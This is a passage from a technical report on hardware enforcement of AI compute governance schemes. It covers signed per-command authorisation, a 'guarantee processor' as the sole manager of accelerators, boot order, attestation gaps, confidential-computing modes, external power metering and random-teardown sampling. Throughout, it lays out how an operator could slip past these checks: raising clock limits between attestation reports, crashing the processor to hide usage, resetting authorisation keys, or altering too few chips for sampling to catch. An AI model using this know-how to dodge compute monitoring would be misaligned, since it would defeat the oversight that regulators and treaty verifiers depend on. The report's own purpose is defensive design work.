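ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026), which made SPDM an international standard in February, includes mutual authentication, in which the device checks the controller's certificate too. This would stop an impostor on the bus, but an operator could still use the server's genuine BMC to raise a power cap, because a certificate establishes which controller sent a command, not whether the scheme permits it.

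### Signed permission for each command

DMTF has a newer standard for permission. DMTF's *All Published Versions of DSP0289* gives its publication date as 8 December 2025. A draft from that October, DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Authorization Specification* (2025), describes how it works:

1. Someone installs a public key in the device, with a policy that defines what the key may authorise. The first installation can take place in a trusted setting such as a factory.
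2. A controller opens a protected session with the device and requests access to a protected function.
3. The device replies with a challenge.
4. The holder of the private key signs the challenge together with the command.
5. The device verifies the signature, checks the key's policy and carries out the command only if both checks succeed.

The signature covers the command, so a hijacked BMC cannot attach it to a different one.

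The draft allows two kinds of authorisation. In one, the BMC gains extra privileges for a session. In the other, the privileges belong to a specific user outside the server, and the BMC only relays messages. For that user's commands, the device checks a signature made with an authorisation key that is separate from the session's keys.

An admission scheme should use the second kind for firmware updates, so that a hijacked BMC could delay an approval but not create one. Giving the BMC privileges is more practical for frequent, low-risk commands, since no regulator could sign every power cap change in a large data centre.

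Krishnamurthy and Phuong, who work at NVIDIA and Microsoft, list PLDM firmware updates and Type 2 controls among the intended uses of DMTF's draft authorisation standard. These are two of the most important paths on an accelerator, but the policy in the draft covers the authorisation system's own commands, such as changing a key. Whoever defines a PLDM or vendor command must also define its policy, so a rule such as "no more than 700 watts" would need a further standard or a vendor's extension.

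Adoption will probably take time. DMTF's *SPDM Authorization* (2024) says the plan at that stage required a new format for protected messages, incompatible with version 1. If the final standard kept that plan, operators would have to update both the BMC and the accelerator. A published standard also does not mean that any accelerator on sale supports it.

Even when fully implemented, authorisation at the device depends on the firmware that runs it. Someone who replaced that firmware could remove the signature check, so the device needs secure boot and control over which firmware versions are approved. Authorisation at the device also does not cover reset and power pins.

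### Who should hold the keys

DMTF's draft assumes that the device's owner needs protection. It defines the owner as the device's user, such as a data-centre administrator, a cloud provider or a tenant. In an admission scheme, the owner is the party that might break the rules, so the owner's keys should not authorise changes to the scheme's keys.

The draft lets the holder of a key with the right privilege lock that key and its policy, so that nobody can change either until the same holder unlocks them. The scheme could install its key before sale, lock it, and give the operator a weaker key for everyday work. The operator's key might cover readings, resets and power caps within an agreed range. Changes to firmware or to that range would need the approvers' signatures, which the scheme could divide among several parties.

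The lock also creates a risk for the scheme, because the draft defines no way to recover a locked key. If the approvers lost their key, they might never be able to change the policy again, so they would need a secure backup.

If the operator could reset a device's authorisation data without the approvers' consent, it could remove the scheme's key and install its own. The draft includes commands for taking ownership of a device and for resetting this data to defaults, and Krishnamurthy and Phuong describe clearing it to factory settings. The device should therefore require the approvers' signature for such a reset, or stop working afterwards until the scheme has registered it again.

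The October draft requires a device to support at least eight keys, while Krishnamurthy and Phuong give a minimum of one. A device with room for only one key could not separate the operator's authority from the approvers', so the scheme's designers should check how many keys each product supports.

### The guarantee processor as the only manager

Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing a server's DC-SCM, the plug-in management module that normally holds the BMC, with one that contains the guarantee processor. The operator would send requests to the guarantee processor, which alone would have the wires and keys to command the accelerators.

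Replacing this module is easier than changing an accelerator. An operator can swap it without replacing the motherboard, it has little effect on the accelerators' performance, and it already receives information such as power use. However, the module in an NVL72 has the same electrical connections as the standard one but is 10% smaller, so a guarantee processor built to the standard size would not fit.

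Version 2.0 of the module standard also changes where a filter can go. It combines many slow signals, including SMBus, I2C and serial lines, on one link between the module and the main board (AMI, 2023). Intel's *LVDS Tunneling Protocol and Interface (LTPI) IP User Guide* describes how each I2C bus event, such as a start or stop, becomes a four-bit code, so one byte can carry the state of two buses. A guarantee processor on the module could control all these signals at one connector. A separate SMBus filter would have to sit after the chip that turns the codes back into ordinary bus signals, and the scheme would have to trust that chip.

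For years, AWS has used a single gateway between each server and AWS's management network. This gateway, the Nitro Controller, is a separate computer inside the server. It authenticates and logs every request, and each AWS management service has permission only for the operations it needs. The controller waits for commands and never starts a connection itself.

### How much code to trust

A BMC runs a web server, a remote console, user accounts, and software for fans and power supplies. If the guarantee processor took over all of this, auditors would have to trust all of it. NVIDIA's 18 BMC flaws illustrate the risk. Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor small and simple enough for outsiders to audit, and a full BMC is too large and complex for that.

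AWS reduced this risk by focusing on the code that outsiders can reach. It proved mathematically that the part of the Nitro Controller that interprets network messages has no memory-safety errors, which attackers often use to take over systems. AWS (2026) also cites a 2023 outside review of Nitro's security claims. Designers of a guarantee processor could follow the same approach if they kept its network-facing part small.

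It would be simpler to leave the ordinary BMC in place and put a small guarantee processor between it and the accelerators. The BMC would still run the web server and control the fans, but it would no longer connect directly to the accelerator board. Auditors could then treat everything on the BMC as hostile.

Petrie and Aarne also worry that, because the module is not on the main data path, an attacker might find it easier to falsify what it reads. That is a serious problem for a guarantee processor measuring a workload from the module. It matters much less for controlling management commands, because a processor on the only management path can refuse a command without seeing the workload. The scheme would still need an interlock on the host link for code and data.

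### Restricting one manager in favour of another

Software on the host can also manage an accelerator, and a guarantee processor on the sideband cannot see those commands. The device itself can block them, however. For example, NVIDIA's *NIC Subsystem Management* describes two host modes for the BlueField-3 network card. In the default "Privileged" mode, the host can update the card's firmware, write to its flash memory and reset it. In "Restricted" mode, the host can do none of these and cannot use RShim. An administrator chooses the mode through the card's BMC, and the change takes effect only after a power cycle.

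Eight detailed settings override the mode if they conflict with it, so the mode alone does not determine what the host can do. An administrator cannot switch to Restricted while any of six of these settings is explicitly enabled, but NVIDIA's list of the six omits the settings for host parameters and the network's congestion-control algorithm. A verifier should therefore read every setting.

BlueField's restriction protects the card from the host and gives authority to the BMC. It would not restrain an operator who controls both the host and the BMC, because the operator could use the BMC to restore Privileged mode. An accelerator could offer a similar mode that only the guarantee processor could change. The host could still submit work but could not change clocks, partitions or stored settings.

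### A worked design for an eight-accelerator board

The three approaches can work together on a hypothetical board with eight accelerators. The secure enclosure contains the accelerators, their satellite controller, the guarantee processor and an interlock on each host link. The operator's ordinary BMC stays outside and runs the fans and power supplies.

Every management wire from the BMC ends at the guarantee processor, except the direct wires for overheating warnings and emergency power reduction. Only the guarantee processor can reach the satellite controller, which passes commands to the accelerators. The guarantee processor also controls the reset lines and the interlocks. The JTAG ports are disconnected.

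The guarantee processor appears to the BMC as the board's management controller. It assigns the addresses of the devices behind it, so the BMC has no address for any accelerator.

Existing accelerators could work in this design even if they don't support signed commands or protected sessions, because the enclosure protects the wires and only the guarantee processor can use them. Newer accelerators could add their own signature checks as a second defence.

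### Start-up order

The guarantee processor has to start before anything it controls. AWS follows this rule in Nitro, where the security chip holds the main processors and the BMC in reset while the Nitro Controller checks its own firmware and then theirs. If the Nitro Controller finds that its own start-up code has changed, AWS immediately takes the server out of service.

The hypothetical board would start in this order:

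1. When standby power arrives, circuits hold the satellite controller and the accelerators in reset and keep the interlocks closed. These are the default states, so they need no software.
2. The guarantee processor verifies its own firmware, checks the enclosure's tamper sensors, and loads its rules and the stored usage total.
3. It compares the satellite controller's firmware with the approved versions and then releases that controller from reset.
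4. It releases the accelerators, which run their own secure boot.
5. It authenticates each accelerator, checks the firmware measurements, and sets the power caps and clock limits.
6. It opens the interlocks, at first only for the driver's start-up messages and later for workloads.

If the satellite controller started first, it could send a command before the guarantee processor had loaded any rules. If the accelerators started first, they could run for a while with whatever settings they had stored.

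The BMC can start at any time because it cannot reach the accelerators directly. This differs from Nitro and lets the fans and pumps run during the checks. Blocker and colleagues want a device ready within 60 seconds of power-on, so the checks need to be quick. If the satellite controller has a 64-megabyte flash chip that can be read at 25 megabytes per second, reading it takes less than three seconds.

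### A permitted power-cap change

Suppose the electricity company asks the data centre to use less power, and the operator wants to lower accelerator 3's power limit from 700 to 600 watts. The accelerator's firmware allows limits from 200 to 1,000 watts, as in NVIDIA's example for the B200, but the scheme only lets the operator set a limit from 200 to 700 watts.

The operator sends the request to the BMC through Redfish, and the BMC forwards it to the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor checks the sender, accelerator, setting, value and current state against the matching allowlist entry. It then writes a new command instead of forwarding the BMC's packet, so nothing hidden in that packet can reach the accelerator.

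Next, the guarantee processor reads back the cap in force, which may differ from the requested one. It records the old and new caps with the time and reports success to the BMC. If the scheme estimates work from energy use, the meter also has to correct, from that moment on, for any drop in clock speed.

A request for 800 watts would fail even though the accelerator's firmware would accept it. The operator could ask the approvers for a wider range, and their signed reply could reach the guarantee processor through the BMC. The BMC could block the reply but could not alter it without invalidating the signature.

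### A refused firmware update

Suppose the operator uploads a genuine firmware package from the accelerator's vendor. The package updates the satellite controller and all eight accelerators, but the scheme has not yet approved the new accelerator firmware.

The guarantee processor copies the whole package into its own memory before it sends anything to a device. It cannot safely check the pieces as they pass through, because it can calculate the hash of an image only after the last piece arrives. By then, a device that writes firmware directly to its final location could have overwritten the old version. Holding NVIDIA's GB200 package, for example, would take about 114 mebibytes of memory.

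The guarantee processor then calculates a hash for each image. The satellite controller's image is on the approved list but the accelerators' image is not, so the processor rejects the whole package and reports to the BMC which image failed. No device has entered update mode, and the accelerators keep working. Installing only the approved image might be possible, but the vendor may have tested the two versions only as a pair.

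If the approvers later accept the image, the guarantee processor has to install the copy it checked, because the BMC could supply a different package if the processor fetched it again.

### When the guarantee processor fails

The guarantee processor has to restart a separate timer circuit every second. If the processor freezes or loses power, the timer runs out, closes all eight interlocks and puts the accelerators in reset. The BMC then stops receiving temperatures, so it runs the fans and pumps at full speed. The overheat-protection circuits keep working.

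Stopping work as soon as the guarantee processor crashes is expensive but hard to avoid. The host constantly sends new kernels to the accelerators, so letting a job finish would mean leaving the host link open without a check. An operator could then crash the processor whenever it wanted to run something forbidden. If the links close instead, the operator loses time and gains nothing from a deliberate crash.

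The guarantee processor should deduct each minute from the operator's allowance before the minute begins. If it instead saved the usage total once a minute, an operator could crash it just before each save and hide almost a minute of work every time. With deducting in advance, an honest operator would lose at most a minute's allowance in a crash.

The disruption from these failures depends on how reliable the guarantee processor is. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators would have 12,500 of these boards. If each guarantee processor failed once in 50 years on average, the data centre would have about 250 failures a year, or one every day and a half. Under the earlier estimates, a fleet of that size would have 29 to 80 other failures a day, so the guarantee processors would add roughly 1% to 2%. Software crashes could add more failures, and each permanent failure would leave eight working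 accelerators idle until a repair centre could open the enclosure.

Routine updates need not interrupt work. AWS replaces the firmware on its Nitro cards while customers' work continues, without relaxing the security controls. A guarantee processor could be updated the same way if its designers planned for it from the start.

Petrie and Aarne propose using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority, mainly so that a backdoor in one would not control the result. This would also let the board keep running after one of them failed. The board should not require all three to agree, because a single sabotaged processor could then stop it. Voting would not help if all three had the same mistake in their rules. The circuit that counts the votes could also fail, although it could be simple enough for engineers to test every combination of inputs.

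## How can an outsider check that no path was left open?

No single test can show that every path is closed. A scheme covers only the paths its designers know about, so an inspector first needs a complete inventory of management paths. The inspector can then combine signed reports from the accelerator with evidence the operator can't easily change, such as power readings taken outside the chip and teardowns of randomly chosen units.

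### Getting a complete inventory

Most outsiders can't get the documents they would need for a complete inventory of an NVIDIA system. NVIDIA's *Collateral References* lists 17 documents and tools for its servers. For 15 of them, it gives only a reference number on NVOnline, the company's partner portal. Those 15 include the out-of-band management architecture for the eight-GPU Hopper board and the firmware architecture for the GB200.

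The other two entries point to public code for a bandwidth test and for an IPMI command that reads and writes I2C. An inventory that lists only specific commands, such as "set power cap", could miss a general command like the IPMI one, which might carry any message to a device on the same bus. An inspector would have to test which buses that command reaches on each server.

For each product, auditors would need a pin list, a command list and a fuse map. The pin list should show where every pin connects, including test pins with no published function. The command list should cover every message each controller accepts, with its effect and the permission it requires. The fuse map should give the meaning of each fuse and its correct state on a production chip.

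NVIDIA already shares some of this material with partners, so showing it to a few auditors would be a smaller step than publishing it. The auditors would still have to compare the documents with real hardware, because a vendor that built a secret path could leave it out of the documents.

Open standards and published BMC code can help an outsider with part of this check. The Open Compute Project publishes the pins on its module connector, and NVIDIA's nsmd code defines many of the messages that a management controller can send to a GPU. The code also includes a mock responder, which could let engineers test a filter without a GPU.

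However, the code shows only what the controller can send, and the GPU may accept more. Even the controller's record of what a device supports can be wrong. In the log attached to one nsmd fix, the software recorded the same event as both supported and unsupported within a second.

Testing the hardware can reveal undocumented paths but can't prove that none remain. When Gu and colleagues scanned the registers of an H100 in confidential-computing mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. A zero could mean that the register doesn't exist or that the GPU is hiding it. The scan only read registers, so it couldn't show what writing to them would do.

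In *SoK*, Wang, Huang and colleagues surveyed 51 designs for protected computing on accelerators and found that only 12 had public source code. Most also lacked parts needed to make attestation reliable.

### What a signed report can cover

Attestation can replace some physical inspection. A random challenge in each request stops the operator from reusing an old report. Gu and colleagues explain that an H100 derives its signing key from a secret fused into the chip and from measurements of its firmware. Changing the measured firmware would therefore change the key.

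NVIDIA's verification software turns the GPU's report into a list of claims. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* documents each field, and the table compares version 3.0 with the information an admission scheme would need.

| Management state | Documented GPU claim | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and driver | Versions, and whether measurements match | Whether the scheme approved them |
| Secure boot | On or off | Nothing at this level |
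| Debug lock | Debug on or off | Which debug functions are open |
| Lifecycle state | None | Whether the chip is in production or repair |
| Power and clock limits | None | Current limits and recent changes |
| Division into instances (MIG) | None | Whether it is on, and the size of each instance |
| Connections to NVLink switches | Optional list of identifiers | Which GPUs share a partition |

A GPU may measure a setting even if its report has no field for it, because some of the report's 64 records may contain hashes of configuration data. But a hash is most useful when there is one correct value to compare it with. A power cap can have hundreds of acceptable values, so the report should state the cap's actual value.

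Verifiers would also benefit from knowing which measurement failed. Version 1.0 of the claims from NVIDIA's remote verifier included a list of mismatches, but the documented fields in version 3.0 give only success or failure. The result also depends on the verifier's policy, because NVIDIA's attestation service can allow for known mismatches. In an admission scheme, the approvers should set that policy, not the chip's owner.

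Reports from the switches can help check the wiring. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* includes secure-boot and debug status, and optional identifiers for the links between switches and GPUs. A verifier could compare the links reported by both ends and investigate any that appear in only one report. This would show which chips are physically connected, but not which ones the operator has grouped into a partition.

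A complete check also has to cover the rest of the server. Intel's *GPU Attestation* warns that a GPU report alone is not a complete solution for confidential computing and recommends combining it with evidence from the host processor. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a common format for attestation results from Intel virtual machines and NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's cloud. An admission scheme would also need reports from the BMC, the satellite controller and the NVLink switches.

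### Changes after the report

A correct attestation report can soon become out of date. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, but a power cap or clock limit can change many times after that without any new software.

Suppose future GPUs included the clock limit in their reports, and one reported a limit of 1,200 MHz at 9:00. The operator could use the BMC to raise the limit to 1,800 MHz at 9:05, then restore it at 16:55. A second report at 17:00 would match the first, even though the chip could have run faster for almost eight hours.

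Asking for reports at random times would help. If the higher limit was in force for half the day, the chance that ten random reports would all miss it is about one in 1,000. But the operator's own equipment may relay the requests, and it could delay each one while it restored the approved limit, so the verifier would need to set a short deadline for replies.

A better report would include the highest limit since the previous report and how many times the limit changed. The accelerator could protect this history by hashing each new event together with the previous hash, so that removing an event would change the final value. Like a usage total, the record would have to survive a reset. NVIDIA's documented GPU claims have no field for such a history.

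The management controller could collect some of this evidence. NVIDIA's nsmd checks its highest-priority sensors every 150 milliseconds and counts how often a device's management interface appears or disappears. An unexplained disappearance could be a sign of a reset or a wiring change. But nsmd keeps these counts in ordinary memory on a controller that the operator manages, so they would be weak evidence against the operator.

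A guarantee processor should read the settings regularly even when it is the accelerator's only manager, because an unexpected value could reveal a path that the inventory missed.

### What NVIDIA's confidential mode closes

Confidential computing on GPUs is the closest working example of closing management paths and then proving the GPU's state to someone else. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the H100 in confidential mode disables JTAG, blocks sideband paths that could reach a tenant's data, and limits the remaining out-of-band paths to anonymous "card health" information.

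In confidential computing mode, the BMC can still send the GPU at least one command over the SMBus sideband. *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, a set of NVIDIA slides, places the BMC outside the trusted components but shows that it keeps limited access to the GPU, with a GPU reset as the example. An inspector should therefore test whether the BMC can also change power and clock limits in this mode, rather than assume that "card health" access is read-only.

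The BMC can also switch confidential mode on or off. Switching requires a reset, during which the GPU blocks access to its memory and erases it. This protects the previous tenant's data, but an owner could turn confidential mode off between inspections, run other work and then turn it back on. An admission scheme could prevent this by opening the host link only when confidential mode is on.

Confidential mode would also remove some evidence that a governance scheme might use. The H100 disables its performance counters in this mode because they could reveal details of a tenant's work. A separate, weaker developer mode leaves them available. A scheme that relied on the counters would have to use developer mode or ask NVIDIA for a protected counter that reveals only a total.

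### How TDISP locks a device

TDISP, a PCIe security standard, offers a more general way to lock a device's configuration. It lets a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host cannot read, decide whether to trust a device. Wu (2022), in *Exploring IO Support for Virtualization Based Trusted Execution Environment*, lists four states: unlocked, locked, run and error. A device normally moves through them as follows:

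1. The host configures the device while it is unlocked.
2. The device enters the locked state, which fixes certain settings. One example is the base address registers, which determine where the device's registers and memory appear to the host.
3. The virtual machine examines the device's certificates, its measurements and a report on its configuration.
4. If the virtual machine accepts the device, the device enters the run state and can exchange data directly with the machine's private memory.

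The device has to keep checking its own configuration. According to *[PATCH 5/7] PCI/TSM*, a proposed change to Linux, the device must move to the error state if someone modifies the locked settings. This is stronger than logging the change, because the device stops operating as a trusted device without waiting for a verifier to notice. The protection still depends on trustworthy firmware, since the device enforces the lock on itself.

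An admission scheme could use the same sequence, with the guarantee processor in place of the virtual machine. It would lock settings such as clock limits, MIG mode and permission to update firmware. It could lock power caps to an approved range instead of a single value.

TDISP's purpose gives device makers little reason to lock those settings today. Intel's guide for device makers (2023) defines TDISP's goal as protecting the confidentiality and integrity of the virtual machine's data, code and execution. A faster clock within the firmware's normal range threatens neither, though it could defeat a meter.

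TDISP could also interfere with an interlock. AMD (2023) explains that the PCIe encryption used with TDISP runs from the host to the device, so equipment between them sees only encrypted data and can't alter it without detection. An interlock on the host link would sit between them, so it would need its own keys, as would a filter on an encrypted management bus.

Support for TDISP on AI accelerators is still developing. Intel announced that NVIDIA planned to support this kind of trusted connection on Blackwell, and expected the surrounding software to be ready later in 2025. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe a single-GPU confidential mode that still passes encrypted data through a shared buffer. TDISP is designed to remove the need for that step, so confidential mode alone does not show that a GPU is using TDISP's lock.

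### Why protecting a tenant is only part of the problem

Confidential computing protects a tenant's work from the operator, but if the tenant trains a forbidden model, the same protection hides the training from an inspector. A developer that is both tenant and operator can also choose whether to use confidential mode.

The protection is more useful if the scheme controls the software in the virtual machine. The host processor can sign a measurement of that software, and a verifier could approve only a version that enforces the rules. On the Blackwell system in the 2026 benchmark, the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. The data centre's owner, like an untrusted cloud operator, would then be unable to read or change the approved software.

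This arrangement would still leave gaps. Gu and colleagues found that the host could alter unencrypted information about the queue of commands between the driver and the GPU. An attacker might use this to repeat, reorder or omit commands, but could not change their encrypted contents. Rule-enforcing software should therefore read back any limit it sets, in case the command never arrived.

Nertney also excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service from the H100's confidential-computing protections. A cloud customer may accept those exclusions because the provider wants to keep its customers. An AI developer trying to evade a treaty would possess the chips and have a strong reason to attack them. A scheme therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the accelerator.

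### Measuring power and speed from outside

A power meter outside the chip can check whether the reported settings are plausible. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power this way. The scheme should use a sealed, calibrated meter rather than readings from the operator's own power supply, which would depend on firmware the operator manages.

The meter's location determines what it can detect. Eight GPUs at 700 watts each use 5,600 watts. If the operator raises all eight to 1,000 watts and uses the extra power, the total rises to 8,000 watts, which a meter on the board would easily detect. If the operator does this to 1,000 of the 100,000 GPUs in a data centre, the total for all the GPUs rises from 70 to 70.3 megawatts, or about 0.4%, which normal changes in the workload could hide.

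Facility-wide power readings are better at revealing a large computing job. For example, Ansari reports that training the BLOOM language model used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. But these readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published false-positive rate for this method. Classifiers that also use network and processor data have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who try to disguise their work.

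Checking a declared setting is easier than identifying an unknown workload. If a GPU reports a 700-watt cap but draws 900 watts for an hour, the inspector can see the mismatch without knowing what the GPU was computing. Detailed power readings could expose a developer's trade secrets, so the meter could send the inspector only a signed statement that power stayed within the approved range.

Measuring throughput is another way to check the reported clock speed. Suppose a calculation limited by the processor's speed takes 12 milliseconds at 1,200 MHz and would take about 8 at 1,800 MHz. If the interlock measures 8 milliseconds while the GPU reports 1,200 MHz, the report is probably wrong. This test would not work with a calculation that mostly waits for memory.

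An operator could set the approved clock speed just before a test and raise it afterwards. The interlock should therefore time ordinary work as well as special tests. Combining throughput with power measurements would also reveal if an operator had lowered the clock to cheat an energy-based meter.

These measurements mainly reveal changes in operating state. Forbidden code that draws the expected power and runs at the expected speed would pass both checks.

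### Seals and random teardown

Seals let inspectors check many units without opening them. Inspectors could photograph each seal's unique pattern when they install it and compare the seal with the photograph at later visits. An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened the unit since the seal was installed, but it can't reveal an earlier alteration or a management command.

Inspectors have to take some units apart to find earlier alterations. They could compare each one with a trusted reference unit, trace its management and JTAG wires and check them against the pin list, and read its fuses and flash memory. The teardown could also reveal a connection missing from the inventory. Circuits inside the chip are much harder to inspect, and a teardown may destroy the unit.

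Inspectors should choose units at random from a complete register of serial numbers and secure them before the operator can swap them. Units the operator sends for repair would be cheaper to inspect, but they are not a random sample, because the operator could hold back altered ones.

### How many units to inspect

The following example is illustrative. Suppose someone has altered 1% of a large fleet, and inspection detects every alteration. The chance that one randomly chosen unit is unaltered is 0.99. For 300 units, the chance of finding at least one alteration is:

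1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. The share of altered units and the quality of the inspection matter much more:

| Units altered | Alterations that inspection detects | Units inspected | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 300 | 95% |
| 1% | Half | 300 | 78% |
| 0.1% | All | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | All | 3,000 | 95% |

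Choosing whole trays can weaken the sample. If inspectors choose 75 trays with four GPUs each, they still examine 300 GPUs. But if the operator alters either all four GPUs in a tray or none of them, the inspectors are making only 75 independent checks. With 1% of trays altered, the chance of finding one falls to 53%.

Larger samples also make false alarms more likely. If inspectors wrongly flag one honest unit in 1,000, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The parties should agree in advance on how a second laboratory will examine a suspicious unit, especially when the result could lead one state to accuse another of breaking a treaty.

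Sampling works best against cheating that requires many altered chips. If an operator with 100,000 chips altered 16,000 of them, as many as the Llama 3 training run used, an inspector who checked 20 chips at random would have a 97% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the operator altered only 100 chips to run a forbidden model, it would have a 74% chance of escaping detection in a random sample of 300.
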